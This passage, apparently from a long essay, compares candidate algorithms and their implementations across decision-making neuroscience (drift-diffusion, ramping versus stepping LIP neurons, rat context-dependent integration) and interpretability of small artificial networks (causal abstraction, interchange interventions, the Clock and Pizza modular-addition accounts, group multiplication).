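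Which code is more efficient depends on what the animal encounters, though. If only one of the two quantities is nonzero at a time, and both are equally likely to vary, the mixed code becomes the more efficient one. To use this argument, a researcher needs to know which combinations of inputs are common in the animal's life, as well as how its neurons work.

Whittington and Dorrell note that artificial networks trained to keep track of position learn the same kind of attractor found in the fly's heading circuit, which they take as evidence that a few constraints can be enough. Lappalainen's networks are a partial counterexample, because 50 copies with the same wiring and the same task reached three different solutions for T4c. The correct group performed best, but only by a small margin, and training on a different task might have changed the order. Whittington and Dorrell say that their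 thesis is "a long way from substantiated", partly because testing it requires circuits whose algorithms are already known.

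## Recordings of many neurons during decisions

In a typical experiment on simple perceptual decisions, a monkey or a person watches a cloud of moving dots. Some of the dots drift left or right together while the others move at random, and the viewer reports the direction by looking at a target on that side. Many researchers thought they already knew that the brain decides by adding up noisy samples of the motion until the total reaches a bound. This standard theory is called *drift-diffusion* because the total drifts towards one bound while noise pushes it about. But people's choices are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem, and recordings from one neuron at a time have also supported a rival account of what the neurons do.

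### Adding up samples or waiting for a strong one

*Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* (Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2020) compares *integration*, in which the viewer adds up evidence over time, with two strategies that don't add it up. In *extrema detection*, the viewer checks samples of evidence one by one, forgets those that fall short of a threshold, and decides as soon as one passes it. In the *snapshot* strategy, the viewer decides from a single sample taken at a random moment. With either strategy, the viewer guesses if the dots disappear before the strategy has produced an answer.

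Integration makes better use of the evidence than relying on a single sample, but accuracy alone usually can't show which of the two a viewer is doing. Suppose each sample averages 0.1 in favour of the correct answer, with a standard deviation of 1. One sample then points the right way 54 per cent of the time, while the sum of 100 samples, which averages 10 with a standard deviation of 10, does so 84 per cent of the time. But someone who takes a single sample will also be right 84 per cent of the time if the samples average 1 instead of 0.1. Experimenters usually can't measure how noisy a viewer's samples are, so they fit the noise level separately for each model. When Stine and colleagues fitted both models to data from six people, extrema detection needed a signal four to seven times as strong, relative to the noise, as integration did.

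People also tend to be more accurate when they watch for longer, which either integration or guessing can explain. If the snapshot comes at a random moment in the first second, a viewer who sees only half a second of motion has to guess on half the trials. Accuracy is then 67 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for a full second.

Another apparent sign of integration is that brief changes in the motion affect the choice about equally whenever they occur. A snapshot strategy can produce the same pattern because it uses only one moment per trial, but that moment varies, so every moment affects the choice on average. Extrema detection should give early samples more influence, since later ones often arrive after the decision. If strong samples are rare, though, this bias is slight, and in simulations by Stine and colleagues it was very hard to detect even with tens of thousands of trials.

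Letting people respond when they are ready rules out the simple snapshot strategy, because people take longer when the motion is weak, whereas the timing of a random snapshot wouldn't depend on motion strength. Extrema detection predicts slower responses to weak motion, since a strong sample takes longer to turn up. It predicts shorter decisions than integration, but reaction times also include delays in the eyes and muscles. If nobody has measured these delays, researchers can still fit extrema detection to the reaction times by assuming that the delays are 50 to 150 milliseconds longer.

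More data help. With 100 simulated trials at each motion strength, a statistical comparison gave no strong support to either model in 63 of 200 experiments, whereas with 1,000 trials it identified the right model in all but one. Stine and colleagues also changed the task so that the models had less freedom:

- The same people did one version in which they answered when ready and another in which the experimenters set the viewing time. The dots were the same in both, so a model had to use the signal strength fitted to the first version to predict the second.
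- In separate trials, all the dots moved together and people responded as fast as they could. These reaction times gave an estimate of the delays outside the decision, which the models then had to use.

Extrema detection failed at least one test in each of the six people. Perfect integration did well for three. For two others, the best account was a leaky total that gradually lost old evidence, with a time constant of about 0.8 seconds, and no model fitted the sixth. Extrema detection predicted the choices of the two leaky integrators better than perfect integration did, so anyone who tested only those two models on choices would have wrongly picked extrema detection. The leak may be smaller than it appears, because even the fastest decisions take some time, which the method counted as delay. *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* (Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues,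 2023) later reached the conclusion in its title using data from humans, monkeys and rats.

### How sudden steps can average to a ramp

If a viewer integrates evidence, some neurons should carry the running total. The leading candidates in monkeys are in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex where many neurons fire before eye movements to a particular place. When the motion favours that place, their average firing rate climbs gradually, and faster when the motion is stronger.

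An average like this doesn't show what happens on any one trial. In the example below, a neuron's firing rate jumps once on each trial, from 10 to 50 spikes per second.

| Time | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

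The average across trials is a perfect ramp, although the neuron never fires at 20, 30 or 40 spikes per second. A neuron whose firing rate climbed steadily through those values on every trial would have the same average.

Single trials would show which algorithm a circuit implements if firing rates were visible, but an electrode detects only spikes. At 30 spikes per second, a 50-millisecond window contains 1.5 spikes on average, and if the spikes come at random, 22 per cent of such windows contain none. Even a good model of the changing rate therefore leaves most of the variation unexplained. In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (2025), a model predicted spikes better than the trial averages did, but it explained only 28 per cent of the variation in spike times for the typical neuron in one monkey and 20 per cent in the other.

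### Ramps against steps in single neurons

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, fitted two models to the full spike trains of 40 LIP neurons. In the ramping model, the firing rate follows drift-diffusion up to a bound. In the stepping model, the rate jumps once, up or down, at a random time. A statistical score that accounts for the models' flexibility favoured stepping in 31 of the 40 neurons. The evidence was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6.

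Both models reproduced the average firing rates reasonably well. They differed more in how much the spike counts varied between trials. The stepping model explained 40 per cent of the changes in this variability, while the ramping model did worse than a flat line.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, objected that steps could not explain other experiments. If the neurons all jumped when the monkey decided, lining up the trials by the moment of response should reveal the jump, but in an earlier reaction-time experiment the average still rose gradually. Neurons jumping at different times could produce a gradual average, but that would not explain the results of another task, in which monkeys saw a sequence of shapes that each provided a little evidence. LIP neurons changed their firing by graded amounts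 after each shape. If each neuron jumped only once, later shapes should have had less effect because many neurons would already have jumped, but the effect did not decrease.

They also thought the comparison was unfair. The monkey was no more accurate after a second of viewing than after half a second, so it probably used only a short part of the motion, perhaps 70 to 310 milliseconds. That part could have started at different times on different trials. The stepping model allowed for this because its jump could come at any time, but the ramp in the ramping model had to start at a fixed time.

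Latimer and colleagues replied in their *Response to Comment* that these arguments concerned claims they had not made. That is fair for the arguments about other tasks, but the fixed starting time affects their own result.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found that the ramping model could stop at an upper bound but not at a lower one. When the motion goes against a neuron's preferred target, the neuron's firing usually falls to about 10 spikes per second and stays there, but the model's rate continued to fall towards zero. Each spike late in such a trial therefore counted heavily against the model, even though the monkey had probably already decided.

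To show how much this mattered, they simulated neurons that followed drift-diffusion. The original method correctly classified 31 of 32 simulated data sets, but after they added a constant 10 spikes per second to every rate, it strongly favoured stepping. Similarly, among the real neurons, it had favoured ramping in 5 of the 9 whose lower rate was below 2 spikes per second, but in only 4 of the other 31.

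Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) then improved both models in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*. When they allowed for spikes that are not completely random, the stepping model still accounted for more neurons than the ramping model. When they also gave the ramping model a minimum firing rate and an output curve that flattened at high rates, the two models accounted for roughly equal numbers of neurons.

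But the improved ramping model fitted many neurons best when its random fluctuations were very large, which made it behave much like the stepping model. A random walk needs about 100 moves to cover a distance ten times the size of one move, but only about 4 to cover a distance twice that size. If each move takes 10 milliseconds, the first walk lasts about a second and looks gradual, while the second lasts about 40 milliseconds and looks like a jump. There may therefore be no sharp distinction between ramping and stepping in these neurons. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* (2021) reports a similar ambiguity in dopamine signals: a ramp fitted about half of single trials better, and a step fitted the rest better.

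### Following one decision in many neurons

Recording many neurons at once lets researchers average over neurons instead of trials. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons simultaneously in each of eight sessions with two monkeys. They used each of three sets of weights to combine the neurons' activity into a single number at each moment of a trial. The first set made the number rise as steadily as possible before a response, the second captured the largest share of the variation in activity, and the third averaged the neurons that responded to one of the targets.

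All three gave similar results. Averaged over trials, the signal formed the familiar ramps, but on single trials it wandered up and down. Its variance across trials grew with time, and values close together in time were more correlated than values further apart, much as in drift-diffusion. Weights chosen to predict the monkey's choice from activity 450 milliseconds after the motion began worked nearly as well at other times, which suggests that a single running total describes the activity well.

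The match in variance and correlation is weaker evidence against steps than it looks. Suppose the whole population starts at 0 on every trial and jumps once, to +1 or −1 with equal probability, at a time spread evenly between 0 and T. By time t, a fraction t/T of the trials have jumped, so the variance is t/T and grows in a straight line, as it does in diffusion without bounds. For an earlier time s, the product of the two values is 1 if the jump came before s and 0 if it didn't, so the covariance is s/T and

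correlation between times s and t = √(s/t)

Unbounded diffusion produces exactly the same correlation. The two processes differ in how their values are distributed across trials. Halfway through, half of the jumping trials are still at 0 and the others are at +1 or −1, whereas the values under diffusion form a bell curve.

The wandering of the individual traces and the gradual rise before responses in reaction-time tasks are both evidence against a jump by the whole population, but they don't show what each neuron does. Latimer and colleagues had pointed out that a population could ramp even if its neurons stepped at different times. If those times were independent, however, much of the variation would average out. In the table's example, the standard deviation at time 3 is 20 spikes per second for one neuron but 4 for the average of 25 independent neurons. Stepping neurons would need a common,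 graded influence on when they step to produce a shared signal that wanders and predicts the choice.

I would treat the algorithm and its implementation as separate questions. The population recordings support integration as the algorithm, but single neurons might still implement it by stepping.

Zylberberg and Shadlen argue that the second question is important because it concerns whether a single neuron can represent a graded quantity.

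Simultaneous recordings can also distinguish brain areas whose activity looks similar when averaged over trials. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) compares LIP with the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that receives signals from LIP and helps to trigger eye movements. The two areas had similar trial averages, except for a large burst in the colliculus that began about 150 milliseconds before the eyes moved. On single trials, however, their dynamics differed.

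Gradual and sudden changes can also occur in the same decision. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025) models a total that accumulates gradually until it reaches a bound, when every recorded neuron switches to a different way of representing the total. A neuron in such a circuit could show both a ramp and a step.

The single running total may partly reflect how monkeys usually report their decisions. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to look at a neutral target once they had decided, and to report the direction only later. They report that parietal activity in this task formed distinct but coordinated representations, so one set of weights may not describe LIP in every task.

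### Three ways to ignore irrelevant evidence

Animals that clearly integrate evidence may still differ in how they select which evidence to integrate. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) played rats about 50 short sounds in 1.3 seconds, each from the left or the right and either high or low in pitch. In one context, the rat had to turn towards the side that had played more sounds. In the other, it had to turn right if more of the sounds were high and left if more were low. The same sounds could therefore require opposite responses in the two contexts.

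To work out how a network could do this, Pagan and colleagues treated the activity of all its neurons as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. They assumed that the running total is a position along a line in this space, the *choice axis*. Activity returns to the line after a disturbance and can stay anywhere on it, much as the bump in the fly's heading circuit can stay anywhere on its ring.

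A sound pushes the activity in some direction, written as a list of numbers i. Part of the push may be along the line and part away from it. As the activity returns, the second part can also move it along the line. The final movement is

s · i = s₁i₁ + s₂i₂ + …

where the *selection vector* s specifies how much a push in each direction eventually counts. In two dimensions, with the first along the choice axis, i = (0, 1) is a push directly away from the line. If s = (1, 1), the activity returns to the line one unit further along. If s = (1, 0), it returns to where it started.

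A sound must move the total further when its feature is relevant, so s · i has to differ between contexts. Pagan and colleagues showed that the difference is always the sum of three parts:

Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi∥ + s̄ · Δi⊥ + Δs · ī

Δ is the difference between the two contexts, and a bar marks the average over them. The first part comes from changing the push along the choice axis (Δi∥), the second from changing the push at right angles to it (Δi⊥), and the third from changing the selection vector. The table gives an example of each. Its last three columns show how far apart the two contexts are along the choice axis after one sound, if activity returns to the line with a time constant of 100 milliseconds.

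| What changes | Relevant context | Irrelevant context | At once | After 100 ms | After 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push along the axis | i = (1, 0), s = (1, 1) | i = (0, 0), s = (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Push away from the axis | i = (0, 1), s = (1, 1) | i = (0, 0), s = (1, 1) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Selection vector | i = (0, 1), s = (1, 1) | i = (0, 1), s = (1, 0) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

All three networks end up counting relevant sounds and ignoring irrelevant ones. Other networks can mix the three methods in any proportion, so Pagan and colleagues represent the possible solutions as points in a triangle, with one pure method at each corner.

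Standard population analyses average trials with similar evidence and plot the path of the activity, which hides the differences between networks. During a steady stream of relevant sounds, all three networks in the table move along the choice axis at the same speed, although the second and third lag by about 100 milliseconds. When Pagan and colleagues built artificial networks at points throughout the triangle, the averaged paths all resembled those recorded from rats and monkeys.

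The irrelevant feature was still visible in the recorded activity, but this doesn't rule out that the brain filters its inputs. A sound can also push activity in a direction that has no effect on the total, so the feature would remain visible even if context had removed the part of the push that does affect the total.

Training artificial networks would have given a misleading answer. Most of the 1,000 networks that Pagan and colleagues trained on the task ended up near the corner of the triangle where only the selection vector changes. Valerio Mante and colleagues had earlier proposed this mechanism for the brain after analysing trained networks. Since networks elsewhere in the triangle also perform the task and match the averaged recordings, the agreement among trained networks may reflect the training method more than how brains work.

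### Differences between individual rats

The response to a single sound is more informative, as the table shows. Because the sounds came at random but known times, Pagan and colleagues could use regression to estimate how each sound moved the activity along the choice axis. They measured how quickly the difference between contexts grew. An immediate difference indicates a change in the push along the axis, while a gradual one indicates either of the other two methods.

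They applied this measure to 3,495 neurons from seven rats that all performed the task well. The results varied widely between rats, and within a rat, the speed for a sound's location didn't predict the speed for its pitch. An average over the seven rats could therefore describe a mechanism that none of them uses.

Some of this variation could be measurement error, especially as four of the rats contributed only 54 to 112 neurons each. But the theory also predicts behaviour. If context takes time to change a sound's effect, a sound just before the decision should have nearly the same influence whether or not it is relevant, while relevance should matter more for an earlier sound. If the change is immediate, relevance should matter equally for early and late sounds.

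The neural and behavioural measures were correlated as predicted (r = −0.73). The correlation was expected to be negative because one measure runs forwards from the sound and the other backwards from the decision. Pagan and colleagues used sounds from the first half of each trial for the neural measure and from the second half for the behavioural measure, so the same random fluctuations could not have produced the correlation. It is based on only 14 points, two from each rat, but measurement error alone is unlikely to have produced it.

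The measure can't distinguish the two slow methods, which have identical rows in the table. It therefore can't show whether the brain filters the evidence before it reaches the circuit that adds it up, or lets everything in and selects there, which is the difference that matters most for the algorithm. Pagan and colleagues hope to estimate the selection vector from larger simultaneous recordings. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (Zhang, Feng and Min, 2025) approaches the same problem through simplified networks. Direct stimulation, which helped to separate theories of the fly's heading circuit, might offer another test. If the same stimulation of the frontal cortex shifted the total in one context but not in the other, the selection vector must have changed, because the stimulation would have bypassed any earlier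 filter.

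## Matching algorithms to artificial networks by intervention

Pagan and colleagues recorded only some of each rat's neurons, so more data might show how the brain ignores irrelevant evidence. Researchers studying artificial neural networks can read the activity of every unit, set any unit to any value, and rerun the same input as often as they like. If several algorithms still fit such a network, missing data can't be the reason.

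In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine that neuroscientists had this kind of access to brains. They argue that it would still be hard to say what it takes for a physical system to implement one algorithm rather than another. Their answer is based on interventions.

### Swapping intermediate values

A network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, might compute (a + b) + c or a + (b + c). The outputs are always the same, but the intermediate values differ. An *interchange intervention* uses this difference. The researcher runs the system on one input, records the intermediate value, and inserts it while the system is processing another input. For example, the researcher could take the value from a run on (10, 0, 5) and insert it into a run on (1, 2, 3).

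| Algorithm | Intermediate value from (10, 0, 5) | Output for (1, 2, 3) after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| (a + b) + c | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| a + (b + c) | 0 + 5 = 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

An output of 13 is good evidence that the altered units held a + b. An output of 6 is less informative, because a swap that had no effect would also give 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Taking the intermediate value from (10, 0, 7) avoids this problem, because a + (b + c) then predicts 8. Researchers try many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

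*Causal abstraction* is the general relation behind the test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping between them makes every matching pair of interventions have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues write this as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the algorithm. An intervention i on the network corresponds to the intervention ω(i) on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation doesn't specify which part of the network represents each variable. A stricter version of the relation therefore assigns each variable its own group of units.

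Trained networks seldom divide up so neatly, because one quantity is often spread across a whole layer. Geiger and colleagues' method therefore rewrites the layer's activity in new coordinates before dividing it into groups. In one task, a network sees two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no if only one pair matches. A natural algorithm judges whether each pair matches and then compares the two judgements. Earlier work by Geiger and others found no groups of units that corresponded to these judgements, but the researchers found corresponding groups of coordinates after rotating a layer's coordinates.

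### One network, two orders of addition

More than one algorithm can pass the test for the same network. For example, a small network could have three hidden units that copy a, b and c, and an output unit that adds them. Replacing the first two hidden values with those from the input (10, 0, 5) gives 10 + 0 + 3 = 13, as (a + b) + c predicts. Replacing the last two gives 1 + 0 + 5 = 6, as a + (b + c) predicts. Both algorithms pass for every pair of inputs, although the network adds the three numbers in one step.

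A second network has two hidden units, one holding a + b and the other c. The test can rule out a + (b + c) for this network. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) put the hidden layer in the same state, so any swap in that layer must have the same effect on both. But setting b + c to 5 in the algorithm gives an output of 6 for the first input and 7 for the second. No mapping to this layer can reproduce both outputs, because the layer doesn't store a separately from b.

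### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search thoroughly for every explanation that would pass the usual tests. Most of the networks learned a single logic gate, a rule that turns two binary inputs into one binary output. XOR, for example, outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1. Each network had two hidden layers of two to five units.

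They used two search strategies. In the *circuit-first* search, they removed units and connections and kept every part that still gave the right answers by itself. They then tried to interpret each unit in each part as a logic gate. In the *algorithm-first* search, they wrote formulas for the target gate and looked for groups of units that passed every interchange intervention.

In one XOR network with three units in each hidden layer, 85 parts computed XOR perfectly. Each could be interpreted in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas on this network, and both passed, with a combined 159 possible placements.

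As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one algorithm-first placement.

The totals overstate the problem, because many of the explanations are nearly the same. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas on another XOR network, and four passed. One was "not both, and at least one", and another was "neither both nor none", which is the same computation with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged on the same units. The other two added a redundant step. I would count all four as one algorithm, which the interventions picked out from the 56 formulas.

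Many of the circuit-first readings come from forcing graded activity into two categories. In the same network, one unit's activity fell as the number of ones in the input rose. The unit counted as a "not both" gate with a low cut-off and a "neither" gate with a higher cut-off. A neuroscientist who described the activity as graded wouldn't have to choose between the two gates.

Some of the ambiguity is harder to dismiss, because either of two units in that network could be where "at least one" was stored, and the intervention test gave no reason to prefer one. The ambiguity persisted in a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that each reproduced the behaviour of those layers.

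Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Brains also use the same neurons for many purposes, so testing an animal on several tasks might narrow the choice of algorithm more than testing it longer on a single task.

### When any algorithm fits

Méloux and colleagues assigned algorithmic variables to particular units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the researcher may first recode a layer's activity in any reversible way, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under four further assumptions:

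- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

A relabelling trick shows roughly how this is possible. The researcher recodes each state of a layer as two entries, the intermediate value that the algorithm requires and a code for everything else about the input. Swapping the first entry between two inputs usually creates a combination that no real input produces. The researcher can assign this combination to any unused state of the layer, and so picks one from which the network happens to give the required output. There are always enough unused states because the activity can take any real value, whereas the set of inputs is countable.

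This mapping is a kind of lookup table. Building it requires complete knowledge of the network, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. So they also tested whether a computer could learn such mappings from examples.

In one test, language models had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bea found a coin, and Bea gave it to", where the right answer is "Ann". The candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible nonlinear mapping and reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy in untrained models with random weights, so the mapping must have supplied most of the solution. When they tested a learned mapping on names absent from its training data, the accuracy was low.

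The theorem doesn't apply to every circuit. The network that stored only a + b and c violates the second assumption, which is why the test could rule out a + (b + c). Neurons that combine many signals into one voltage violate it too. If the locust LGMD's voltage follows log θ′ − αθ, many combinations of speed and size produce the same voltage, and no recoding of that voltage can recover the speed. The theorem is a bigger problem for claims about large populations of neurons, whose joint activity may preserve almost all the information about the stimulus.

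### Restricting the mapping

The obvious reply is to allow only simple mappings. Most researchers already do, usually *linear* ones, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the units' activities. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this choice in a language model with 410 million adjustable weights. The linear mapping's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start. But they could not give a formal argument for linearity based on this result, and the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have supplied part of the solution.

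A linear mapping can also miss information that a network stores in a nonlinear form. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them this way. Linearity doesn't guarantee a unique answer either, because the copying network fits both orders of addition without recoding. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which compares networks through linear maps that can't amplify activity, likewise notes that an algorithm and a network can match in more than one way.

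Geiger and colleagues defend restrictions on the mapping by appealing to the purpose of the explanation. If the aim is only to control one precisely defined behaviour, they are inclined to accept even a contrived mapping, since the researcher can use it to find which changes to the network will have the desired effect. Usually, though, researchers also want to predict what the system will do with new inputs. A child who compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by judging each pair should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A mapping that works only for the original pictures gives no reason to expect this.

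They illustrate the worry with a circuit that stores two values: whether the first pair matches, and the final answer, which it works out directly from all four objects. It never judges the second pair, but that pair matches exactly when the two stored values agree, so a suitable recoding makes the circuit fit the algorithm that judges each pair separately. The intervention this requires is complicated. To set the first judgement to "same", the researcher must fix one stored value and also make the other depend only on the second pair. Many people would say that this circuit uses a different algorithm, and its failure on a new kind of object would support that view.

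I find this reply convincing as a guide to research, but it makes the choice of mapping depend on evidence from outside the original task. If the mapping was flexible, a good fit to one set of stimuli is weak evidence for an algorithm, but the evidence is much stronger if the same mapping, left unchanged, also works for stimuli not used to find it.

The choice of mapping also matters for brains, because neuroscientists commonly use linear regression to relate neural activity to a model's variables. In the locust, a signal for speed and one for log speed would be indistinguishable under a mapping that can take exponentials. A linear mapping can distinguish them if the recordings cover a wide enough range of speeds for the logarithm to differ clearly from a straight line.

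### Clocks and pizzas

Small networks that learn *modular addition* are a practical example. Modular addition works like a clock face, where 10 + 3 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on circles, and the researchers argued that these networks then used one of two algorithms to add them.

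The *Clock* algorithm adds the two angles. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90, which makes 390 degrees, or 30, the position of 1. A network that represents angles by their sines and cosines has to multiply to do this, because

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The *Pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and doubling its direction gives the answer.

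| Sum | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Twice that direction | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 0° and 30° | 15° | 30° (1 o'clock) | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 30° (1 o'clock) | 0.26 |
| 6 + 7 | 180° and 210° | 195° | 390° = 30° (1 o'clock) | 0.97 |
| 1 + 7 | 30° and 210° | None | None | 0 |

A network can double the direction using absolute values instead of multiplying the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Units that cut off negative values can easily compute absolute values. Pizza's weakness is that the midpoint of two opposite numbers is the centre of the circle, which has no definite direction. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

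Zhong and colleagues compared two versions of a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers have a mechanism called attention, which normally lets the inputs determine how strongly each one counts. In one of the two versions, attention was constant instead.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's sensitivity to each input | 99% | 33% |
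| Variation in the correct answer's score among pairs the same distance apart, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

The constant-attention network behaved like Pizza. Its confidence depended on how far apart the two numbers were, and when Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances. After this change, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Its equal sensitivity to both inputs is weaker evidence for Pizza, because constant attention already treats them alike. In networks with intermediate amounts of attention, the measurements moved from one pattern to the other, and some networks may have combined the two algorithms.

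Two papers in 2025 argued for a common description of these networks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compared the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets a number be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a trained network, each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are neighbours on that circle, and several circles together leave one candidate. The groups overlap, so the method works even when the modulus is a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors to use as divisors.

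McCracken and colleagues found evidence for this across many architectures, training settings and clock sizes. Units in the first layer after attention nearly always responded to a sum of one wave in a and another in b, and the number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of hours. But they accepted that Clock and Pizza circuits could compute these groups in very different ways. If an algorithm includes its intermediate quantities, two different algorithms can share a template at this level.

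Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, made the stronger claim that the intermediate quantities are also the same. They downloaded two of Zhong's trained networks, one of each supposed type, and analysed together all the first-layer units that used the same circle. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in the signals entering these units, and the points formed the filled disc that Pizza predicts, whereas Clock predicts points only on the rim. The units in the supposed Clock network were also most active when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of Pizza.

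This is better evidence than a template that covers both networks, because it concerns the quantity on which the two algorithms disagree. It comes from looking at groups of units inside the same networks, whereas the 2023 study relied mostly on outputs and sensitivities. I think it seriously weakens the claim that the normal-attention network used Clock. But it doesn't account for the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured at the output, and two networks can share a first layer and still process its signals differently afterwards.

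Neither account covers every solution. Only about 34 per cent of Zhong's one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular arrangements of the numbers, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes such arrangements as a robust finding across studies of modular addition. Some of the other transformers arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

### Three accounts of shuffled cards

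A similar dispute concerns networks that learn to combine *permutations*, or ways of reordering a set of objects. Given two shuffles of five cards, the network must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The 120 possible shuffles form a *group*, and combining two of them is called group multiplication.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use representation theory, a branch of mathematics that describes the members of a group as matrices. Multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. They based this proposal on the networks' weights and output scores, and checked it by removing parts of the networks. They concluded that networks consistently learned this algorithm, although the matrices varied between networks.

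Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. They looked at the signals entering each hidden unit before the unit cut off negative values. Nearly every unit received only a few distinct values, which depended on which *coset* a shuffle belonged to. A coset is a set of shuffles, such as all those that move the card in position 5 to position 2.

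In one example, a unit helps to determine whether the combined shuffle moves the card in position 5 to position 1. The first shuffle sends that card to some intermediate position, and the second shuffle brings a card from some position to position 1. The combined shuffle moves the card from position 5 to position 1 only if those two positions are the same.

| Position | Signal if the first shuffle sends the card there | Signal if the second shuffle takes its card from there |
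|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The signals cancel exactly when the positions match. If the first shuffle sends the card to position 2 and the second takes its card from position 4, the total is −4, so the answer is no. The unit outputs zero for both −4 and 0, but a partner unit with the signs reversed can distinguish them. Twenty-five facts of this kind, one for each pair of starting and final positions, are enough to identify any shuffle of five cards.

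Progress on the dispute came from examining individual units more closely and then intervening to test each property of the proposed circuit. The earlier study had also used interventions, but removing a part that is important in both accounts damages the network whichever one is correct.

The accounts may also overlap. Any function of a shuffle can be written in terms of the matrices of representation theory, just as any sound can be written as a sum of pure tones. A unit that responds to a card's position has an especially short description in these terms, so finding such a description in the weights is weak evidence that the network multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation, even in a setting this simple and well understood.

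In 2024, Wu and colleagues offered a third account, meant to help unify the other two. They also tested it differently, by turning it into a proof that the network's accuracy could not fall below a certain level. An explanation that leaves out an important step will give a poor guarantee, even if everything it includes is true. This makes the proof a good test of completeness, but two different explanations could both give good guarantees.

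### Learning speed as evidence

All these methods look for parts of a network that correspond to steps of an algorithm. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, argues that such parts may be rare, and proposes defining a network's algorithm by how quickly the network learns other tasks.

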